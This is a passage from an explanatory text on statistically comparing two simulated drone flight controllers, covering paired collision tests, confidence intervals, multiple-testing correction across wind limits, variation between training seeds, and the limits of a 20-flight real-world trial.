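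| Other wind limits | 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.9 m/s², with Holm's correction for the four tests |
| Training | Ten seeds per method; separate validation flights select one controller from each |
| Comparison of methods | All 20 controllers fly another 200 starts each |

With 700 starts, the main test has about 83% power if the two controllers' collisions are unrelated, and about 92% if half of the new controller's collisions happen where the old one also collides. The plan requires 7,000 simulated flights for the two selected controllers and 4,000 for the comparison of methods.

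Suppose the old controller collides in 36 of the 700 episodes and the new one in 15, including 8 in which both collide. The old controller alone then collides in 28 episodes and the new one alone in 7, which gives p = 0.0005. An approximate interval for a paired difference is

(c − b)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

With b = 7 and c = 28, the reduction is 3.0 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 4.6.

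The success rate falls from 88% to 86%. In 54 episodes only the old controller succeeds, and in 40 only the new one. The same formula gives a change of −2.0 points, with an interval from −4.7 to 0.7. The new controller therefore only just meets the limit of 5 points, and may leave more drones stuck.

At the other wind limits, the tester finds these p-values:

| Wind limit | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|
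| 0 m/s² | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 m/s² | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 m/s² | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 m/s² | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The developer can also claim an improvement at 0.75 m/s², but the results don't show whether the controllers differ at the other three levels.

For the claim about the method, each trained controller counts as one observation. If the ten old controllers average 5.5% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the ten new ones average 3.0% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference is 2.5 points with a standard error of √(3²/10 + 2²/10), or 1.1. The 95% interval, which allows for the small number of training runs, is 0.1 to 4.9 points. This is much weaker evidence than the p-value of 0.0005 for the two selected controllers.

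All these results are for random wind. The tester also trains a separate worst-case opponent against each selected controller and reports in another table how many starts lead to a collision.

Finally, both controllers fly real drones from 20 starts. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating between the policies in one session without telling the evaluator which one is running. In their own tests, a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials before the lab was reorganised and in 0 of 8 afterwards, from the same starting conditions. If they had tested a second policy only after the change, they could have blamed that policy for failures caused by the reorganisation.

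Twenty pairs of real flights are too few to confirm a reduction in collision rate from 5% to 2%. The test needs at least six pairs in which one controller collides and the other doesn't, and only about one is likely. Even if the new controller completes all 20 of its flights without a collision, its true collision rate in such flights could be as high as 14%. The flights can still expose simulator errors that affect both controllers.
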